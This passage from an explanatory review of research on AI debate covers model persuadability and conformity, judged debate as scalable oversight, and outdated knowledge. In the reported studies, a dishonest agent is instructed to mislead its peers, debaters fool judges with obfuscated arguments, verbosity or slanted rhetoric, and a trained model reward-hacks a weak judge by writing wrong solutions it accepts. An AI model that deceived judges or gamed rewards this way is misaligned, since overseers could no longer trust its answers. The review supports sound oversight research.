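| Du and colleagues | One false sentence | Llama 3 and Gemma 3 | More persuaded | Less persuaded |
| Du and colleagues | One false sentence | Qwen3 chat models | About the same | About the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | One turn | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion | 30.3% | 64.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One turn | InternVL3, 1 and 8 billion | 42.1% | 64.7% |

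The percentages show how often the model resisted, so higher is better. The evidence that size helps is fairly consistent among small models. Above about 30 billion parameters, the disputed Qwen result is almost the only evidence.

University of Arizona News' *Study* describes an experiment that tested seven models with repeated false statements in long conversations. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the falsehoods most often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least often. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, as expected if stored knowledge helps a model resist. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. The newest model in the experiment, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products. DeepSeek-R1's poor score for persuadability is also doubtful, because it came mostly from sarcastic answers that the researchers could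 not reliably interpret.

### Why the results depend on the test

GPT-4o-mini's scores varied far more between tests than most models' scores varied with model size. It resisted persuasion on 84% of the general yes-or-no questions after four turns. In DuET-PD it kept 29% of its right answers after three turns, and with pictures it kept 16% after one turn.

One likely reason is that the DuET-PD knowledge questions were harder. GPT-4o-mini started with the right answer to only 43% of them, and some of those answers were probably close to guesses. A model is easily talked out of a guess, and it should be. The questions about general facts, by contrast, were ones that GPT-4o, a related model, had answered with at least 95% confidence.

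The tests also differ in what they count as a failure. One of the more persuasive styles in the experiment with false sentences was a supposition, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France". A model that then answers yes when asked whether London is the capital may be going along with the premise. DuET-PD also measured whether models accepted good corrections, and University of Arizona News reports that four of the seven models in that experiment always corrected their errors when given a second chance. In the three studies that compared models within a family, a model that ignored everything the user said would have scored perfectly.

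Huang, Kwak and An raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95% by instructing it to keep its correct answers when someone argued against them, and to nearly 99% with extra training. They did not test whether it would still admit a mistake. DuET-PD trained a model only to resist, and its results show that such a model can also resist valid corrections.

In these studies, language models also wrote the misleading messages in advance, so the messages could not answer a model's particular objections as a determined person could. This hardly mattered for the small open models in DuET-PD, because repeating the wrong answer worked about as well as giving evidence for it. But evidence made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abandon 41% of their right answers, averaged over both subjects, compared with 32% for repetition. Being able to adapt would probably help an arguer most against models like these, which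 respond to the content of an argument.

### A dishonest agent in a debate

A debate adds another place for bad faith to enter, since one of the agents may be the dishonest party. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran an early test of this. Three agents debated for three rounds and then voted. One of them had instructions to defend a wrong answer and persuade the other two, and the software reminded it after every round not to change its mind. (A debater assigned to the wrong side before a judge has a similar job, but there everyone knows that one side is wrong.)

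The group's accuracy was 10% to almost 40% lower than in honest debates. Adding more agents or rounds did not eliminate the drop.

Some of this loss would have occurred without any persuasion. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a majority vote among three agents that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so the group's accuracy falls by more than 25 points, to 64%.

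The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, because the dishonest agent votes the same way throughout. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 points over the debate on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. GPT-4o groups lost about 6 points on two of the tests and gained 3 and 9 on the others, and their honest agents moved away from the dishonest agent's answer. This was already a large improvement in 2024, but when the dishonest GPT-4o agent generated several arguments and used the most convincing one, the group lost 5 points on the misconceptions test instead of gaining 3.

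### Right answers lost in honest debates

Debate can also lead agents to abandon a right answer when none of them is trying to deceive. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On three tests, they compared a vote over the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

The debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell for every group, by 3.4 points on average. The average loss on MMLU was also 3.4 points, with results ranging from a loss of 12 to a gain of 5.6. On the GSM8K word problems, where an agent can check each step, accuracy barely changed on average. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern on common-sense questions is too consistent to be chance. Accuracy changed by less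 than a point on every test for groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents, so most of the loss occurred in groups that included a weaker model.

Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents were being sycophantic towards one another, so they told them that they would earn a payoff for correct answers and nothing for agreement. Changes from right to wrong did not clearly become less frequent, and in many cases they became more frequent.

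Agents also sometimes change their answers without being persuaded. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these changes from persuasion by asking some agents to reconsider without showing them anything new. They gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the roughly one-fifth on which the copies disagreed. On those questions, the agents changed 37% of their answers when simply asked again. A study without this control could mistake many of these changes for peer influence.

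The peers did influence the agents. After seeing what the others had chosen, the agents gave up 29% of the answers they had kept on reconsideration. Of these 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Seeing the peers' full reasoning raised individual agents' accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% with reconsideration alone. But over all 4,900 questions, a vote after either procedure was right 77.35% of the time, because the debate corrected 107 group answers and spoiled another 107. The debate also used 57% more tokens.

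### Following the majority

In a debate, an agent may change its answer because of the arguments or because it is outnumbered. Conformity experiments isolate the second reason. They adapt a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Asch's subjects went along with the actors about 32% of the time.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) retested 12 open models on questions that each had already answered correctly alone. The new prompt listed seven other participants who had all chosen the same wrong letter, with no reasons. The models switched to that letter 13.3% of the time. When they reasoned before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

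This differs from sycophancy because the participants are not the user, so the model has nobody to please. Soffer and colleagues also found that the models gave in more readily to a majority labelled as AI systems than to one labelled as human, which is hard to explain as a habit of pleasing people.

On most of the tasks, models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed in about 28% of cases, those of 7 to 14 billion in 10%, and those of 27 billion or more in 7%. The researchers think size reduces conformity indirectly, by making more of the questions easy. Even a large model conformed more on the tasks that were hard for it. This explanation would also help explain why the single-model studies disagree, since a larger model has an advantage only on questions that are easier for it than for the smaller one. Some of the small models' right answers were presumably lucky guesses, which would exaggerate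 the effect of size.

A single dissenter did little to reduce conformity in the models, which is discouraging for debate because it often depends on one agent noticing a mistake. In Asch's experiment, one actor who gave the right answer cut conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. One correct participant among the seven lowered it only from 7.1% to 6.0% in the large models, and slightly raised it in the small ones. Without reasoning, the small and medium-sized models mostly kept the wrong answer unless it was close to losing its majority. The participants gave only answer letters, though, while a dissenter in a real debate can explain why the others are wrong.

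Labels also gave the wrong majority more influence. When the prompt described its members as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems, the models conformed 23.5% of the time. When the one correct participant lacked the label, that rose to 35.8%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by claiming a credential that nobody checks.

Current frontier models also follow majorities, but only towards answers they find plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the gap in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it used each word. Then they gave it a choice of words, first with no other participants and then after up to ten others had all picked the word it used less often.

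Ten participants made the model choose a word 49 percentage points more often if it was another of the model's frequent choices. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but with a similar meaning. There was no increase for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

Several words can correctly fill the gap in such a sentence, so following the group was often harmless. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports research in which this tendency let large populations of agents reach a consensus without outside prompting. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou think a few agents could manipulate a model by leading it through small, plausible steps to a conclusion far from where it started, though they did not test this.

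### Debates in which positions held

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) seems to contradict all of this. Groups of two or three recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discussed 50 opinion questions about politics and society. The models' final choices matched their original ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

The members' statements to one another changed far more. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. A transcript full of agreement or quarrelling can therefore be a poor guide to whether anyone has changed position.

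Differences in design help explain how both kinds of result can be true. Each member of Qian's groups faced one or two others, not a unanimous group of seven or ten, and had already stated a choice and given reasons for it. In two open models whose internal probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the stated choice stayed close to 1 even after a peer objected. By contrast, every trial in the test with missing words was a new conversation in which the model had said nothing yet.

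The studies also count different things. Hao's high rates of change apply only to questions on which the agents disagreed, and the five copies of GPT-4o agreed from the start on nearly four-fifths of the questions. Qian counted every question, including any on which the members already agreed. Opinion questions also have no answer key, so a peer can't show a member that it has made a mistake. Steady positions on these questions therefore don't show whether a model would resist a dishonest opponent or refuse to accept a valid correction.

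### The liar and the lone witness

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments, one for each kind of failure, in which the right response is known.

In the first, a model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model of this. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the model could discover the lies. If one scout called a road fast and two others called it slow, the model could suspect the first scout and discount its reports about roads that no other scout had seen.

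Newer Claude models did better than older ones. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

The second experiment used "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. For example, four agents might have to choose between two candidates for a job. All four know that Ana has better references than Ben, but only one knows that Ana has lost her licence to practise. Ben is the better choice on the full evidence, even though the evidence they share favours Ana. For the group to choose correctly, the agent that knows about the licence has to realise that this fact is decisive and mention it, and the other three have to believe it.

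Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 such tasks. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts led them to the wrong choice.

A vote without discussion would be almost useless on these tasks because three of the four agents have seen only the misleading evidence. This is a rare case in which the agents have to rely on the discussion itself to reach the right answer. But a single agent with all the facts in its prompt was right nearly every time. If one prompt can hold all the facts, it is better to put them there than to distribute them among agents and hope that a debate will recover them. Debate is more clearly useful when the agents belong to different organisations and cannot share their documents.

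A more suspicious model would catch more lying scouts in one task, but in the other it would be more likely to dismiss the one agent that knows about the licence. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle this conflict by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount a witness with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents that meet once, with no record of one another's past honesty, can judge only by the content of the messages.

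Mythos 5 did well on both the scout and hidden-profile tasks, so its advantage can't come merely from trusting others more or less. It may come from its size, which Anthropic does not publish, or from its training, and the experiments can't separate the two. In another Anthropic experiment, where teams of agents built a computer game, the newest model tested, Sonnet 5, was the only one whose agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Mythos Preview, which had found far more software vulnerabilities than Opus 4.8 in a separate test, mostly avoided conflict by having each agent keep to its own files. Skill at working with others therefore does not simply follow from general ability, and some of the improvement on the scout and hidden-profile tasks may be due to training.

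## Opposed debaters and a judge

In a judged debate, one of the two sides usually has to defend something false, so a dishonest agent is expected rather than a fault, as it would be in a peer debate.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. A model would debate copies of itself during training and earn a reward whenever the judge picked its side. If honest debaters win more often, training should make the model honest, and users would then need only its opening answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

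In the original game, both debaters choose what to argue and may agree. Most experiments instead assign one of them the wrong answer to test whether the judge notices.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only how long the express service takes, rather than compare beaches, prices and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska without answering the case for Bali.

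The full case for any answer is like a tree, with objections to each point and replies to each objection. A debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are skilled, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

Counting prime numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge makes her split her total at each step, and Bob says which part is wrong:

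1. Alice says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the 3.
2. She says there is 1 from 9 to 12 and there are 2 from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the 2.
3. She says there is 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16. Bob disputes the second.
4. She says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. Alice can't hide the error by splitting the total differently, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong part. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 steps.

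Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a more general version of this argument. The class NP contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. A single model can convince a careful judge of such an answer by supplying the proof. But a claim that the first player can force a win in a long board game usually has no short proof, because the proof has to cover every possible reply. Deciding whether such a claim is true, when the number of moves is limited, is a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

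Two perfect players can settle the question about the game by playing it once while the judge checks the rules and the score. Irving and colleagues prove that the same approach works for every problem in PSPACE, given a suitable judge and a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy for debates before human judges.

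They also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

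### False cases that are too long to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but if the primes are large enough, neither debater can work out which. If Alice splits the range Bob picks into ten twice more, and Bob guesses each time, he finds the error in only one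 debate in 1,000.

Bob won the earlier debate because he could count the primes in each range. Here, a debater can easily tell a lie that is practically impossible to refute, even though both debaters know it is false.

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing power can win under such rules. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be far too long to write, even if the model's own version is short.

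### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further.
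4. After several rounds, a person judges a claim that is simple enough to check. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

Alice can also gain between rounds by catching Bob in estimates that don't fit together.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and hiding an error gives her no advantage. If all ten claims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time.

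Bob can exploit how small that gain is. If Alice's conclusion requires all ten claims, he can reject a true conclusion by pretending that exactly one claim is false, while being off by only 10 percentage points on each. The method therefore needs arguments in which small errors in the claims can cause only small errors in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

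For the ten claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Suppose instead that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most of them do. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. With a lower ρ, training needs fewer debates before honesty earns a noticeable reward.

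Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can correctly judge every claim in its argument and the argument is stable. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even when it is true, so the method errs towards rejecting good arguments. Many mathematical proofs would count as unstable because they depend on every step, and the researchers suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

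The guarantee also requires Bob to have more computation than Alice, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so Alice can make only a few claims per step. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and it constructs that strategy using the correct answers, which real training wouldn't have. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability. The researchers leave tests with language models to future work.

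### Judges who can't see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the first large test with language models as debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story, typically around 7,000 tokens long, and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 150 words per turn. The judge could not read the story, but software marked every quotation that matched the text exactly.

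For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a setup researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting them question the debaters made no difference.

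The verified quotations probably matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Chen and colleagues use game theory to argue that if debaters can say anything without penalty, their messages may carry no information and a sensible judge would ignore them, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. A quotation that software has checked is harder to fake, although a debater can still choose a misleading one.

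Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and one used pictures that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and adviser, and four models of varying ability served as judges.

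Debate beat the single adviser on all nine sets, but the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time by design. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test. Three of the four judges did better with debate when texts were hidden, but only GPT-3.5 clearly improved when nothing was hidden.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the stronger model arguing for the answer it preferred, as it would in ordinary use. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions. Judges caught its wrong choices much more often when an opponent argued back, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent, probably because agreeing with the model usually gave the right answer. Debate is therefore more attractive when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

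### Judges who see the same evidence

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports larger gains without hidden texts. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

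| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can verify it. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge has little to learn from a critic that is no better at recognizing correct solutions.

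A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that one round worked as well as three. The complexity argument depends on step-by-step narrowing, which these results don't support. Three short rounds may be too few to show the value of narrowing, but for now a user can get most of the gain by asking a strong model for one critique.

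### Judges with opinions of their own

People often come to a debate already believing one side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. Some sessions used two GPT-4o debaters, and others used a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the truth about half the time. All the models could cite reference material.

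| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between their final scores with debate and with the adviser. The gap was wider for mainstream judges because the adviser misled them more. When it argued against a right answer, about 60% of mainstream judges gave the answer up, compared with 39% of sceptics. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over the adviser could be due to chance.

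In the detailed results, judges with a lone adviser finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was truthful more often, they would match debate's 70.1% accuracy when the adviser was truthful about 70% of the time, and exceed it when the adviser was truthful more often than that. This favours using a better model instead of debate, provided that the model is honest and its errors aren't concentrated on the questions that matter most.

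People don't reliably notice when a lone adviser is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure, models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only among people already confident of the truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology before 507 people, divided among five conditions. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is real, but with only about 100 judges per condition, 57.6% is not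 clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and took a majority vote, debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Having the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after), so independent votes were enough for these judges, as they are for many groups of models.

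Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold false beliefs, and these judges often kept them after the debate. They may just have been following instructions, so this is weaker evidence against debate than it seems.

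### Training with a judge

All of these experiments used models that were already trained, whereas the original proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge, which had no answer key, assessed solutions by itself, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so rewards rose as accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, largely prevented this.

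Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak only with the critic. This matters more than the difference in peaks because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a round in which the first model could reply made up for this. This is some evidence that rebuttals matter more in training than with finished models.

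### How skill changes the outcome

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. Making a single adviser more persuasive made judges less accurate. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters could raise accuracy further.

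Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters, mostly on questions about a text hidden from the judge. The advantage of arguing for the truth may also depend on what the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more convincingly for positions they already held. If both debaters believe the same myth, the one assigned to defend it may have the advantage. Style can also outweigh substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted rhetoric moved human verdicts about 8.6 points towards whichever side used it.

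More skilled judges reach more accurate verdicts, but they don't necessarily gain more from a debate. Very weak judges may be unable to follow the arguments. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge in Carro's study, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. A judge as capable as the debaters may have nothing to learn from them. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself with no hidden text, it did worse than when it answered alone.

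Judges therefore gain most from debate when they can follow an argument but lack information that the debaters have and can prove. A hidden document creates this situation fairly reliably, while a difference in ability does so only sometimes. However, reading the document would help the judge more than a debate about it. Khan's model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, compared with 76% after a debate. Debate makes more sense when the evidence is too long for the judge to read but a disputed passage is easy to look up.

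## Outdated information

A judge who looks up a disputed passage may find that it is out of date. The facts in a model's parameters also go out of date. If a country elects a new president after a model's training cutoff, training the model on more text from before the election won't teach it who won. A larger model may know more about the candidates, but that only helps it make a better guess.

### How quickly facts go out of date

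Mohsin and colleagues define the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when a user asks about it, given that it was true at the cutoff. If a share *c* of facts changes each year, the staleness after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ

If 5% of facts change each year, 0.95¹·⁵, or 92.6%, are still true after 18 months, and 7.4% are stale.

Facts vary widely around this average. If a fact changes at a steady rate, the chance that it is out of date is 1 − exp(−rate × time). A football club that replaces its head coach every two years on average has a rate of 0.5 a year, so the coach's name has a 53% chance of being out of date after 18 months. Over the same period, there is almost no chance that the name of a capital city will go out of date.

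Neither formula includes the number of parameters. A developer can reduce staleness only by shortening the time since the cutoff, and retraining costs the most for the largest models.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

A developer's published cutoff date can be misleading. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which a model's average score suddenly dropped.

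| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |

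Most of these models dated their own cutoffs too early, and gpt-oss-120B was off by almost three years. A model can't observe its own training, so it has to answer from text about earlier models or from what its developer taught it.

Some models' scores dropped twice, which Pęzik and colleagues think may reflect separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop within a week of one another in February 2023. The companies are unlikely to have had such similar training schedules, so a change in the questions, or in the web text they all collect, seems a more likely cause.

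Pęzik and colleagues also measured how often models declined to answer questions about events after their last measured drop. Gemma 3 declined 46% of them at 27 billion parameters and 13% at 4 billion, and they conclude that small models are more prone to hallucinate about recent events. The gap is much smaller in other families. The two gpt-oss models declined 32% and 28%, and Llama 3.1 declined 86% at 70 billion parameters and 81% at 8 billion. Ministral declined 92% with only 8 billion parameters, so how a developer trains a model to abstain appears to matter more than the model's size.

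### What year it is

A model can also answer as if it were still an earlier year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking models directly for the current year. They also gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". A model's implicit current year is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

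Changing the year in the prompt affected a model's direct answer far more than its verbs. After training on prompts that stated the year, a 1-billion-parameter model named the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched only 1.7% of them.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5's verbs matched 36% of the target years at 2 billion parameters, about 1% at 4 billion and 9 billion, and 53% at 27 billion. When asked directly, Gemma 3 named the right year 99% of the time at 12 billion parameters but only 30% at 27 billion.

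The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, so most required a far bigger shift than the year or two that usually separates a model's training cutoff from a user's question. The researchers also did not test whether a model with the wrong implicit year gives more outdated answers. Still, the results give reason to doubt that adding today's date to the prompt, as some developers do, fully solves the problem.

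### Old answers and invented answers

Outdated answers are hard to catch because they don't look like guesses. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) uses dated Wikidata records to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave an outdated answer, naming Tuchel, a former coach. Asked the same about NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that appears nowhere in the club's Wikidata records. That answer is probably a hallucination, although the records could be incomplete.

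The researchers tested whether various signals could tell facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 54% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Other measures of confidence did about as badly.

Outdated information is a serious problem for voting and debate, which rely on disagreement between drafts to expose an error. Thousands of documents may name a team's former coach, so every draft can give the same outdated name.

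The models' internal activations held more information. A simple classifier trained on them ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time. On facts that had already changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula for a single fact still scored 71% using only how often they had changed, compared with 91% for the classifier.

Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that could look up only one question in five. Choosing questions at random would catch about 20% of the outdated answers. The classifier caught 63%, the formula 49%, and the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer 45%, so uncertainty helped somewhat here. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and its internal signal was slightly weaker than that of a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. These results don't show whether much larger models have a clearer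 signal.

### One up-to-date model among several

Agents with the same training cutoff lack information about the same later events. If a club changed its coach after that date, three copies of a model will agree on the old name, and debating won't produce the new one. At most, they can warn the user that coaches change often and that the name should be checked.

Models from different developers often have different training cutoffs. The seven models in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how models interpret the same text, had cutoffs from August 2023 to early 2025. In a mixed group, one model may have been trained on a recent fact, but the others can easily outvote it.

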